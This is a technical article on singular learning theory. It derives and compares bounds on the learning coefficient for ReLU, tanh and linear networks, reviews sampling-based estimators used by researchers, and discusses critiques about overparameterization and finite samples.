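The formula can also overestimate the coefficient, because the conditions on different groups aren't always independent. For any z, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, so two units facing in opposite directions can reproduce a linear function. Suppose the true function is 1 + |x| on the same interval, represented by one unit active for x > 0, one for x < 0 and one everywhere. The formula gives a coefficient of 1 for each unit and 3 in total.

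Ignoring their scales, the three units have six parameters. But the function has only two linear pieces, each with a slope and an intercept, so K grows quadratically in four directions. One of the two remaining directions changes the slope of the always-active unit while the other two units compensate exactly, leaving K unchanged. The other separates the two boundaries, and K grows as the cube of the distance between them. The local coefficient is therefore 4/2 + 1/3 = 7/3.

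Aoyagi's approach is exact when the boundaries can't move. In a network with one input and no biases, every boundary is at x = 0. The units with positive input weights and those with negative input weights form two separate linear networks. With one output, λ is 1 for the true function |x| at every width of two or more. For the zero function, λ is ½ at every width, because all input weights can have the same sign, which leaves only one condition. In a tanh network of the same shape with width H, λ for the zero function is about √H/2.

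In the example with 1,000 units, the upper bound of 5.5 comes from parameters where the redundant units are dead, so shared boundaries don't affect it, but they do affect the local coefficient at other parameters that also compute the true function exactly. That coefficient is about 337 if all 995 redundant units duplicate true units with output weights of the same sign, and 503 if they instead have zero output weights and separate boundaries within the range of the inputs.

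## Bounds computed at a single parameter

Training leaves a network at one point of the optimal set, where the local learning coefficient can be far above λ. In the ReLU example with 1,000 hidden units, the coefficient is 5.5 at some optimal parameters and about 503 at others. To describe a particular trained network, we need the value at its own parameter.

An upper bound on the coefficient at any optimal parameter is also an upper bound on λ, but it need not hold at neighbouring parameters. Every ball around an optimal parameter P contains smaller balls around the optimal parameters near P, so the coefficient at P is no larger than the coefficients at those parameters. A network whose training stops close to P can therefore have a much larger coefficient than the one at P.

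### A counting rule for redundant units

Kurumadani's 2026 bound applies to networks with one hidden layer and no biases. In its main application, the bound is computed at the parameter where the H* true units have their true weights and all weights of the redundant units are zero. This parameter is singular because either the input weights or the output weights of a redundant unit can move away from zero without changing the function, but usually not both at once.

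The activation must be analytic and zero at zero, and the inputs must be bounded. For non-polynomial activations, the (m + n_out)H* weights of the true units impose independent conditions if the inputs have positive density near the origin and the true units have nonzero input weights, no two of them equal or opposite. Each condition adds ½ to the bound.

Kurumadani describes the contribution of the redundant units as a shopping problem:

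- Each item is one Taylor condition, which requires the coefficient of one monomial in one output to be close to zero. Its price is the degree of the monomial.
- The stock at price p is n_out times the number of monomials of degree p, or nothing if the activation has no Taylor term of that degree.
- The budget is the number of redundant input weights, m(H − H*).
- The demand is the number of redundant output weights, n_out(H − H*). The shopper buys no more items than this.

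The shopper starts with the cheapest items and can buy a fraction of the last one. The bound on the local coefficient is half the sum of (m + n_out)H* and the number of items bought.

Kurumadani works through a tanh network with one input, one output and four hidden units, where the true function is tanh(x). The three redundant units give a budget of 3 and a demand of 3. The first item takes 1 from the budget, the second takes 3, the third takes 5, and so on. The budget therefore covers the first item and two thirds of the second, or 5/3 items in total. The bound is ½(2 + 5/3) = 11/6, compared with 4, which is half the parameter count.

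The earlier argument about shrinking input weights gives the same number. Keeping the three redundant input weights below ε^(1/6) adds ½ to the exponent, and the only remaining Taylor condition, the linear one, adds ⅓. These sum to 5/6, and the true unit adds another 1. In general, the best cut-off is ε^(1/(2p)), where p is the order at which the sum of the Taylor conditions' orders, added from the lowest up, first reaches the number of redundant input weights.

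For networks with one input, Kurumadani also applies the rule at a parameter where the redundant units have zero output weights and the same input weight as a true unit. With one output, the numbers used in the rule are then 2, 3, 4 and so on. The next table gives both bounds for the true function tanh(x).

| Redundant units | Bound, all redundant weights zero | Bound, duplicated input weights | Half the parameter count |
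|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 100 | 6 | 7.36 | 101 |

Each new unit adds 1 to the budget, which raises the bound by 1/(2p) when the next item to buy has price p. These increases shrink as the lower-priced items run out, but they never reach zero.

The smaller of the two bounds equals Aoyagi's exact λ for one-input tanh networks. The theorem alone guarantees equality only if a certain matrix has full rank for every nonzero choice of the redundant input weights. In the example with three redundant units, the matrix loses rank whenever one of these weights is zero or two have the same absolute value.

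The rule also covers activations that the earlier exact results do not, such as swish, z/(1 + e^(−z)), whose Taylor series has terms of degrees 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. For the zero function and a network with one input, one output and 100 units, the bound is 5.2 for swish and 5 for tanh.

### When demand sets the bound

With one input and one output, the budget always runs out before demand does or at the same time. With many inputs and few outputs, the budget is larger and many more items use little of it, so demand can be the limit. This happens when the items needed to meet demand use an average of at most m/n_out units of budget each.

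Suppose a tanh network has ten inputs, one output and H hidden units, and the true function is zero. The ten inputs give 10 monomials of degree 1, 220 of degree 3 and 2,002 of degree 5, and the numbers keep rising quickly. We calculated that, at every width up to about 157,000 hidden units, the H lowest-degree monomials of odd degree have a total degree of at most 10H, the number of first-layer weights. Over this range the bound is therefore H/2, which also follows from setting all output weights to zero. This is well below 5.5H, half the parameter count, but no lower than the coefficient with a frozen first layer.

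### Where the counting rule overestimates

For polynomial activations, Kurumadani generally proves the bound only when the true function is zero. If the true function is nonzero, the output of a true unit is a combination of monomials, so the conditions on the true and redundant units can overlap. Linear activations are an exception because a change of basis separates the true map from the rest.

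The linear case also shows that the bound can be higher than the exact λ. Let the true function be zero and m = n_out = H = 10. The proof uses a parameter whose redundant input weights form a matrix B of full rank. Near that parameter, the network's output can change in 100 independent directions, each of which adds 1/2 to the bound, so the bound is 50. The exact λ is 37.5, because the parameters that dominate the posterior have a B of rank 5.

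By our own calculation, a tanh network of the same shape has a similar gap. We restrict all 100 input weights to be below ε^(1/6), which adds 100/6 to the exponent. The cubic and higher Taylor terms are then at most of order √ε, so only the linear terms need further conditions. After we rescale the input weights to ordinary size, the product AB must be below a multiple of ε^(1/3) instead of √ε. This adds two thirds of the linear network's coefficient, or 25, so λ is at most about 41.7. Comparison with the linear network shows that λ is at least 37.5. The counting rule gives 50, which is therefore too high by between 8.3 and 12.5.

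### The earlier formula for semi-regular models

Kurumadani's counting rule replaced a simpler formula that doesn't work at singular points of the optimal set. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, calls a model semi-regular at an optimal parameter if the Hessian of K there is not zero. Let d₁ be the rank of the Hessian. The log-likelihood ratio (the log of the true probability divided by the model's) then changes to first order in d₁ independent directions. Suppose that in the other d − d₁ directions it first changes at order q. The formula is

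λ(w*) = ½[d₁ + (d − d₁)/q].

A direction with a first-order effect counts as one parameter, and each of the others counts as 1/q of a parameter. In a two-parameter version of the binomial mixture described earlier, K is approximately θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ near the optimal parameter. Here d₁ = 1 and q = 2, so the coefficient is again ¾.

The formula is exact if the order-q change is nonzero in every remaining direction and independent of the first-order changes. This condition implies that there are no other optimal parameters nearby. A network's optimal parameters usually form continuous families, but at a smooth point we can drop the coordinates that run along the family and apply the formula to the rest.

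At a typical optimal parameter of a one-input tanh network with a true function of zero, the formula gives the correct local value, H/2. For 100 units, H/2 is ten times λ. The formula can't give the smallest local value, which occurs at the all-zero parameter, because several families of optimal parameters cross there and we can't remove them all by dropping coordinates. Kurumadani cites the large discrepancy with known values as the reason the 2026 paper studies singular points.

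### Bounds from the rank of the Hessian

The rank of the Hessian alone gives both a lower and an upper bound on the local coefficient:

d₁/2 ≤ λ(w*) ≤ d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4.

The lower bound is Muta and Imaizumi's, described earlier. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proved the upper bound in algebraic form, for a threshold equal to 2λ. The upper bound equals the semi-regular formula with q = 2, but it doesn't require the independence condition.

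To see why it holds, choose coordinates (u, v) centred on w*, where u covers the d₁ directions with nonzero curvature and v covers the rest. Consider the box where each coordinate of u is at most √ε and each coordinate of v is at most ε^(1/4). We can check the terms in the Taylor series of K one by one:

- Terms of the form u² are of order ε.
- There are no terms of the form uv or v², because the Hessian is zero in the v directions.
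- There are no terms of the form v³ either, since they would make K negative on one side of w*.
- Terms of the form uv² and v⁴ are of order ε, and all others are smaller.

K is therefore at most a constant times ε throughout the box, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4).

The argument requires w* to be an optimal parameter in the interior of the region, with positive prior density. It also requires K to have a Taylor expansion up to fourth order, which it may not have for ReLU networks. In the earlier example of two ReLU units that share a boundary, if we fix both output weights at ½ and vary only the two boundaries, the local coefficient is ½ + ⅓ = 5/6. This exceeds the upper bound of ¾ that the argument would give with d = 2 and d₁ = 1.

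The gap between the two bounds is (d − d₁)/4, which is large for a wide network because the upper bound adds ¼ even for directions in which K doesn't change. For example, a linear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and 100 hidden units has 2,000 parameters. If the true map has rank 2, the Hessian has rank 100 at a typical optimal parameter. The bounds are then 50 and 525, and the local coefficient is 50. Half the codimension of the optimal set is also 50, so knowing that set's dimension helps far more here than knowing only the Hessian rank.

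Graziani removes some of this excess for networks with polynomial activations. Rescaling a hidden unit's input and output weights in opposite directions doesn't change the function, so the improved bound doesn't count these symmetry directions in d. If rescalings are the only continuous symmetries, this removes H of the H(m + n_out) parameters in a network with one hidden layer. The bound still grows with width when there is more than one input or output. It holds only at "full" parameters, which every nontrivial symmetry changes. The all-zero parameter is excluded because rescaling doesn't change it.

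### Testing the Hessian bounds where all weights are zero

If the true function is zero, the all-zero parameter is optimal, and in linear and one-input tanh networks it has the smallest local coefficient. In networks with at least one hidden layer, all first derivatives of the function are zero at this parameter. The Hessian is therefore zero, and the bounds become 0 ≤ λ ≤ d/4.

A tanh network with one input, one output and H hidden units has 2H parameters, so the upper bound is H/2, while the true value is about √H/2.

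For a linear network with L matrices of size H × H, the upper bound is LH²/4. It grows in proportion to depth, while the exact λ falls and then levels off. The next table shows this for H = 10.

| Matrices L | Parameters d | Hessian upper bound | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 250 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 27.5 |

The bound gets worse with depth because the box argument uses only that K grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance. In a deeper linear network, K grows as the 2L-th power, so we can use a larger box. The larger box improves the bound from LH²/4 to H²/2, which doesn't depend on L, as in the section on depth. Finding this improvement requires derivatives of much higher order than those in the Hessian.

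Using terms of K beyond second order does not improve the bound's dependence on the width of the tanh network. At the all-zero parameter, K still grows as the fourth power in most directions. The low-error region is large because the Taylor terms of different units cancel in many special directions, and neither the Hessian rank nor the lowest order of K measures the number of these directions.

The Hessian bounds don't determine whether λ is independent of the number of parameters. The upper bound is never below d/4, so it grows with d even when λ does not. The lower bound is zero at the all-zero parameter, so it doesn't show that λ grows. Linear and tanh networks with one input, one output and H hidden units have the same parameter count and the same zero Hessian at this point, so the bounds are 0 and H/2 for both. But λ stays at ½ for the linear network and grows like √H/2 for the tanh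 network.

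## Numerical estimates across widths and depths

No exact formula gives the local learning coefficient for transformers or most other networks trained in practice, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The method builds on Watanabe's 2013 theorem for the global coefficient, which Lau and colleagues adapted to a single trained parameter w*.

### How the estimator works

The estimate is

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

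where L_n is the average loss on n training examples. The expectation runs over parameters w drawn with probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours parameters with low loss. The inverse temperature β is below 1, which flattens the posterior. The second term pulls the samples towards w* with strength γ.

Researchers usually draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starting at w* and taking many small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the log density, computed on a random batch of data, and adds Gaussian noise. Researchers then discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

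This gives λ because, if we ignore the logarithm in the volume rule, the sampled errors have a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε), so nβ times the error has a gamma distribution with shape λ and mean λ. Watanabe showed that the estimate is unbiased as n goes to infinity when β = 1/log n. With this β, nβ is about 72,000 for n = 10⁶.

At finite n, estimates of λ can be wrong even with perfect sampling when the multiplicity θ is above 1. For the network abx with K = a²b² and uniform sampling over the square, we calculated that the estimate is 0.42 at nβ = 72,000 and 0.31 at nβ = 30, whereas λ is 0.5. For a chain of ten weights, λ is still 0.5, but the estimate at nβ = 72,000 is below 0.04. Estimates can therefore fall as a network gets deeper even if λ doesn't change.

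### Step size, pull strength and chain length

Furman and Lau found that the step size is the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high, or the chain diverges and returns no estimate. They recommend calculating how often a standard correction for numerical error would accept the steps, and tuning the step size until this happens 90 to 95 per cent of the time. The step size should be reduced if the rate is below this range and increased if it is above, although the paper's text swaps the two adjustments.

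Chains that are too short also give low estimates. The loss along a chain rises at first and then levels off, and even a slow upward drift at the end can indicate a serious underestimate.

The pull strength controls the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that a local coefficient always requires a choice of scale. Enlarging the neighbourhood can only lower the exact coefficient. If the pull is too strong, the chain can't fully explore the flat directions.

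Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, we can write down the effect of the pull exactly. If the Hessian has eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_d, then perfect sampling gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμᵢ/(nβμᵢ + γ).

A direction with curvature far above γ/(nβ) adds ½ to the estimate, and one with curvature far below it adds almost nothing. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes the estimate as half the number of directions that the data constrain at the chosen scale.

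Researchers tune these settings separately for each experiment. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight chains of 4,000 steps, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each, and chose the step size and nβ by trying a grid of values on a few training runs. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, depending on the experiment. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) looked for ranges where changing the settings didn't change the estimate.

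### Furman and Lau's test on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks provide a demanding test because Aoyagi's formula gives the true λ. In 2024, Furman and Lau generated hundreds of these networks in six size classes. For each network, they drew the number of layers and the width of every layer uniformly from a range. They then drew the weights from a standard normal distribution and gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of being reduced to a random rank. The resulting network was the true function, and its weights were w*.

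| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Layers | Widths | Step size | Steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

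The estimates were close to the theoretical values in all six classes. They remained accurate when Furman and Lau trained each network by gradient descent and sampled around the learned weights instead of the true weights. Furman and Lau show the agreement in graphs and don't state an average error.

Furman and Lau tuned the settings once per size class. Some chains diverged and gave no estimate, and some others had low acceptance rates, which suggests that their estimates may be unreliable. The largest class has fewer networks, partly because computing resources were limited.

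The comparison is also between local estimates at w* and Aoyagi's global values. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but were not certain. A gap like the one between 42 and 50 in the earlier example with ten hidden units would be hard to see on the logarithmic axes of their main graph.

In the largest networks, the chain length limited the region explored more than the pull did. Along a flat direction, 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ move a weight by about √0.001 ≈ 0.03, while a pull of strength γ = 1 would allow a distance of about 1. This did not prevent accurate estimates, but we can't infer the size of the explored region from γ alone.

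In 2025, *From Global to Local* removed the ambiguity between local and global values by generating optimal parameters whose exact local coefficients are known. It compared five samplers at two kinds of parameter. The tests at "special" parameters, where the local coefficient equals the global minimum, included networks with up to 100 million parameters. The coefficient is usually larger at "generic" parameters and much harder to compute, so those tests used networks with only about 10,000 parameters.

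Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic parameters but consistently too low at special ones. Two samplers that adapt each weight's step size gave estimates that varied less but were systematically too high at generic parameters. In the larger networks, these adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, which was accurate only at step sizes where many chains diverged. The comparison of special and generic parameters used each sampler's most accurate step size, which researchers can't identify when the true coefficient is unknown.

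No theory yet explains why these samplers are accurate. The usual convergence proofs require the gradient of the log density to grow no faster than linearly. The loss of a linear network with L matrices is a polynomial of degree 2L, so its gradient grows faster than linearly whenever there is a hidden layer.

Neither test measured how λ changes with size on a fixed task, because widths, depths and true maps all varied together. In a smaller experiment, Furman and Lau kept the task fixed and trained linear networks of several widths and depths to learn a 5 × 5 map of rank 5. For such a map, λ is 12.5 at every width and depth that can compute it. Furman and Lau used the estimates to detect increases in the learned map's rank during training, rather than to compare networks of different sizes.

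### A fixed task with varying width

Published estimates that vary only the width or depth of a nonlinear network seem to be rare. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and a squaring activation on the task of addition modulo a prime p. Each input is two one-hot vectors of length p, one for each number to be added, and the network has p outputs.

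At a fixed p, networks of all widths learned to generalize, but the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units. The estimate therefore tracked the parameter count and did not level off over the widths tested.

This agrees with a formula that Cullen and colleagues derived for parameters where every hidden unit contributes something different to the function. Each unit has 3p weights and one rescaling symmetry, so it adds (3p − 1)/2 to the local coefficient. For p = 23 and 100 hidden units, the formula gives 3,400, slightly less than half the parameter count (3,450).

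In theory this growth has to stop, because a squaring network can only compute quadratic functions. For p = 23, the general formula levels off at 12,431.5 once the network has about 366 hidden units. But the formula doesn't account for the task's inputs. Modular addition has only 23² = 529 possible inputs and 23 outputs, so fitting every output imposes at most 12,167 conditions. With 529 or more hidden units, the output weights alone can satisfy them. By this count, λ is at most 6,083.5 however wide the network becomes.

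Even below the ceiling, growth of the estimate in proportion to width doesn't imply that λ grows at the same rate. Suppose a smaller network can already compute the true function, and all 3p weights of each redundant unit are kept below ε^(1/6). Each redundant unit's output is a product of three small factors, so it contributes at most order ε to K and adds at most 3p/6 = p/2 to λ. For p = 23 this is 11.5, compared with 34 for a unit that contributes to the function. The trained networks may have spread the solution over all their units, which would put their local coefficients well above the minimum.

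Cullen and colleagues suggest a different correction, which replaces the width in their formula with the number of distinct units with nonzero output. Redundant units would then add nothing to λ. The earlier network b(ax)² is a counterexample if the true function is zero, since it has no units with nonzero output but its λ is ¼.

### Language models of different sizes

The closest evidence for language models comes from Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text in the same order. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) estimates local learning coefficients for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Both width and depth vary across the family. The larger models also reach a lower loss, so the models don't all compute the same function.

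The estimates were "on the order of hundreds" for all sizes, while half the parameter count rose from 7 million to 3.45 billion. Urdshals and colleagues describe the estimates as unrealistic for large networks and list them as a problem with the estimator, so the similar values may not show that the coefficient is nearly independent of size.

The settings can explain much of the result, because they make an estimate above a few hundred unlikely for a model of any size. The study used nβ = 30 for every model, so the estimate is 30 times the average increase in loss. An estimate of 300 means that the sampled models' loss is on average 10 nats per token higher than the trained model's. Uniform guessing among roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. An estimate of 1,000 would need an average increase of 33 nats, so the sampled models would have to be far worse than random guessing.

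Measuring a coefficient of one million while keeping the average loss increase at 0.1 nats would require nβ = 10 million. The theoretically justified temperature β = 1/log n gives a large nβ for large datasets, but Urdshals and colleagues found sampling unstable there.

The pull was also strong (γ = 300), so in the quadratic approximation a direction counts fully toward the estimate only if its curvature is well above 300/30 = 10. For the in-context regression transformers described earlier, with nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, this threshold is about 1/3,000. The two losses and sets of weights aren't directly comparable, but the estimates describe neighbourhoods at very different scales.

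The step size also changed with model size, from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, and the number of steps fell from 200 to 100. The product of the two, a rough measure of how far a chain can spread, is almost 700 times smaller for the largest model. The sampler adapts the steps to the size of recent gradients, which may offset some of the difference. If it doesn't, the estimates for large models are too low relative to those for small ones.

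For these reasons, Urdshals and colleagues mainly compare checkpoints of the same model. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values and recorded how many were needed to keep the loss increase below 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98). The estimates therefore contain information about how a model changes during training, but this check doesn't show that their absolute size is correct or that they are comparable between models.

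*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the volume around a trained network directly. This needs only a few samples, whereas SGLD may need many passes through the data before the loss settles. The method gives the volume at one chosen tolerance, so finding λ would still require knowing how that volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero.

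### Why agreement on linear networks doesn't carry over

In a linear network, the local learning coefficient at a typical optimal parameter is half the number of directions in which the loss curves upwards. An estimator that counts constrained directions is correct if all these curvatures are large enough. Nonlinear networks can have many curvatures that are positive but extremely small.

The tanh network with a frozen first layer shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the network has one input, uniform between −1 and 1, one output, and 100 hidden units with fixed input weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true function is zero, so w* has zero output weights. The exact coefficient is 50, but the hidden functions overlap so heavily that only two combinations of them have curvature far above the threshold at n = 10⁶ and γ = 1. So the formula for quadratic losses gives an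 estimate of about 1, even with perfect sampling. Increasing n to 10¹² raises the estimate only to about 2.

Widening this network from 100 to 10,000 units raises the exact coefficient from 50 to 5,000, while the estimate at n = 10⁶ rises from about 1 to 1.5. Judged by the estimates alone, the coefficient would seem almost independent of width. Increasing γ from 1 to 10 barely changes the estimate for 100 units, so varying the settings wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. The small value describes how the network behaves at that sample size, but it isn't the exponent in the volume rule.

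Furman and Lau also tested ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. SGLD gave almost the same estimates as a slower sampler that uses the full dataset and corrects numerical errors. This suggests that random batches caused little error, but both samplers used the same finite temperature, and no exact coefficient was available for comparison.

In practice, w* may also not be an optimum. If nearby parameters have lower loss, the chain can drift towards them, and the estimate can be negative. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* avoids this by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained model's own predictions, which is zero at w*. Furman and Lau used the same idea when they tracked linear networks during training. The estimate then describes the function the network has learned, which may differ between networks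 of different widths trained on the same task.

Accurate local estimates at several widths wouldn't give an upper bound for all widths, because the growth rate can change far outside the widths researchers test. In the earlier tanh example with 100 inputs, the upper bound Λ changes slope at about 515,000 hidden units.

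## What the bounds do and do not show about overparameterized networks

A network is overparameterized if it has more parameters than the true function requires. In machine learning, the word usually also means that the network has more parameters than training examples. Each extra parameter of a regular model adds 1/(2n) to the leading term of the error, so classical statistics suggests that a very large network should predict poorly.

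The theorems on λ show that this rule fails for Bayesian learners with enough data. For a ReLU network with bounded inputs, the bound on λ stays at half the size of the true network when units or layers are added. Extra units don't increase λ in a sufficiently wide linear network, and they increase it less and less in a one-input tanh network. Two realizable problems with the same n and d can therefore have very different asymptotic Bayesian errors.

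*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) calls λ the correct way to count a deep network's effective parameters. That is fair for a Bayesian learner with a realizable true function and a large enough sample, since λ then replaces d/2. Nagayasu and Watanabe connect their ReLU theorem to practice by noting that people rarely know how many layers a task needs, so they choose a network that is probably too large. It is harder to say whether the theorems explain why such networks work, because practical training departs from their assumptions in several ways.

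### The cost in the constant term

The ReLU theorem bounds the sum of the generalization errors at all sample sizes below n by B log n + C, where C depends on the size of the network. We can estimate the redundant units' share of C in the earlier example, which had five true units, 1,000 hidden units and B = 8.

Let the single input x lie between 0 and 1, and give all weights and biases standard normal priors. A hidden unit computes max(0, bx + c). Since bx + c is linear in x, it is negative on the whole interval exactly when it is negative at both ends, where it equals c and b + c. If we plot b horizontally and c vertically, c < 0 holds for directions from 180° to 360°, and b + c < 0 holds for those from 135° to 315°. Both hold from 180° to 315°, an angle of 135°. All directions are equally likely under the normal prior, so a unit is dead, meaning it outputs zero for every input, with probability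 135/360 = 3/8.

The probability that all 995 redundant units are dead is (3/8)⁹⁹⁵, which adds a constant 995 × ln(8/3) ≈ 976 nats to the bound. At n = 10⁶, the leading term is only 8 ln(10⁶) ≈ 111 nats. It would not exceed the constant until n reached about 10⁵³.

This is still much smaller than the classical penalty. At n = 10⁶, the three parameters of a redundant unit would add 20.7 nats in a regular model, compared with 0.98 nats here. Averaged over a million samples, 976 nats is an error of about 0.001 nats per sample. Over a thousand samples, it is about one nat per sample, the error of a prediction that is off by 1.4 standard deviations of the noise. The bound is almost useless at that sample size, even though λ is just as small.

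The real cost may be much lower, because the construction counts only one kind of solution. Any five of the 1,000 units can play the part of the true ones, which saves about 35 nats. We can save far more by leaving the redundant units switched on. Suppose that their input weights and biases stay random and the learner averages over their output weights. By Jensen's inequality, the redundant units then cost at most

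½ Σ log(1 + nνᵢ),

where the νᵢ are the mean squares of independent combinations of the hidden functions. For ReLU units on an interval, νᵢ falls like 1/i⁴. If the inputs are uniform, fewer than 50 of these values exceed 1/n at n = 10⁶, and we estimate the total cost at about 110 nats. At n = 1,000 it is about 23 nats.

This term grows roughly like n^(1/4), so the dead units give the better bound only at around ten billion samples or more. They keep the coefficient of log n independent of width, but at a million samples a different part of parameter space gives a better bound. The constant therefore seriously weakens the proof as an account of finite samples, but it doesn't show that wide networks predict badly.

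### More parameters than samples

All the results on λ hold for a fixed network as n goes to infinity. Watanabe's 2026 theorem explicitly assumes that n is much larger than the width. In many practical networks, d is close to or greater than n.

Joar Skalse made this a central complaint in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. His example is a network with 500,000 parameters that learns to recognize handwritten digits from 50,000 images. In a regular model of that size, λ/n would be 5 nats per image, whereas guessing uniformly among the ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3 nats, so the asymptotic formula doesn't apply at this sample size. Skalse added that classical learning theory already explains why well-behaved learners generalize with unlimited data, so the puzzle is why networks do so well with limited data.

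A reply attributed to Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, defends the asymptotic formula λ/n as more informative than classical bounds based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings a class of functions can produce. Those bounds cover the worst case over data distributions, while λ/n describes the average error for a particular data distribution, prior and network. Foré agrees, however, that deep learning researchers are often interested in finite samples, which the formula doesn't describe.

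In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* ("SLT" is singular learning theory), Dmitry Vaintrob tried to measure how large n has to be. He took a tanh network with one normally distributed input, one output, 128 hidden units and no biases, and let the true function be zero. He expanded the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution. The coefficients of the high-degree polynomials are tiny, so a learner with n samples can detect only the first few. Each detectable coefficient adds at most about ½ to the estimate of λ.

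Vaintrob took λ to be 64, half the width, and concluded that the estimate could reach this value only with an astronomical amount of data. The exact formula gives 5.65. A commenter pointed out that 64 was far too high, and Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction. Vaintrob accepted it but maintained that it didn't change the fundamental issue.

The correction changes the number of samples required. For input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficient of degree k falls roughly like exp(−π√k), and only odd degrees occur. An estimate of 64 requires at least 128 detectable coefficients, up to degree 255, and therefore about 10²² samples. An estimate of 5.65 requires only 12 coefficients, up to degree 23, and therefore a few million samples.

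That is a minimum, however, and there is another reason to expect slow convergence. The argument for the exact value relies on the posterior concentrating at small input weights. At this width the cut-off for those weights is n^(−1/46), which is 0.74 for a million samples and still 0.37 for 10²⁰. The sample size needed to reach any given small cut-off grows exponentially with the square root of the width. Vaintrob's objection therefore still holds for this network, although his original figures do not.

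He also sampled from the posterior and found that the estimated coefficient rose roughly as (log n)² over the range he tested. The free energy would then grow as (log n)³ instead of log n. He warned that sampling at such low temperatures is difficult and that the measurements could be wrong.

If he is right, the learner does better at realistic sample sizes than λ/n predicts. That would support the conclusion that parameter count is a poor guide to error, but λ would not be the reason.

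The commenter also raised the linear case, where λ doesn't depend on width once the network is wide enough. Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower there, and said the same of activations whose Taylor series have very few terms. The asymptotic formula also works at smaller n in a wide linear network. With standard normal weights and 1,000 hidden units, each entry of the matrix product has a prior standard deviation of about 32. The prior is then almost flat over the distances that matter, so the network behaves like ordinary regression once n is well above the number of regression coefficients. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob makes two exceptions to his criticism, one for highly symmetric tasks on linear and shallow quadratic networks and one for very small models with around 20 parameters.

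High dimension can also change the form of the free energy. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob discusses a mean-field analysis of networks that learn modular addition. Mean-field theory describes a wide network by the distribution of its units' weights. In this analysis, each unit contributes a fixed amount to the leading free energy, given by a numerical integral that need not be rational. λ is always rational, so the predicted quantity can't be λ. Vaintrob reports that experiments agreed with the prediction.

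### Targets that no small network computes exactly

Half the size of the true network is small only if a small network computes the true function exactly. This is rarely guaranteed for real data, and a slight change in the true function can change λ enormously.

A one-input tanh network with 100 hidden units has λ = 5 when the true function is zero. If the true function is instead a sum of 100 different tanh units, with nonzero output weights so small that its mean square is 10⁻¹², all 200 parameters matter and λ is 100. But a million samples carry only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats of information about the difference between this function and zero. The learner's predictions and errors are therefore practically the same in the two problems, although λ differs by a factor of 20.

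Vaintrob points out that exact singularities are unstable, because almost any small error in the model removes them. The theorem then predicts the behaviour of a nearly regular model in the limit. As the tanh example shows, that limit may be irrelevant at every achievable sample size.

The free energy bound copes better with approximation than λ does. Suppose that some network with s parameters fits inside the learner and approximates the true function with error K_s. If we keep the learner's parameters near that network, as in the ReLU proof, we get approximately

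F(n) − nS ≤ nK_s + (s/2) log n + constants.

This holds for every size s, so we can choose the one that gives the lowest total. A larger approximating network reduces the first term and increases the second. The next table shows the result for K_s = 1/s, without the constants.

| Samples n | Best size s | Bound on the summed error | Average per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 47 | 429 | 0.043 |
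| 10⁶ | 380 | 5,260 | 0.0053 |
| 10⁸ | 3,295 | 60,700 | 0.00061 |

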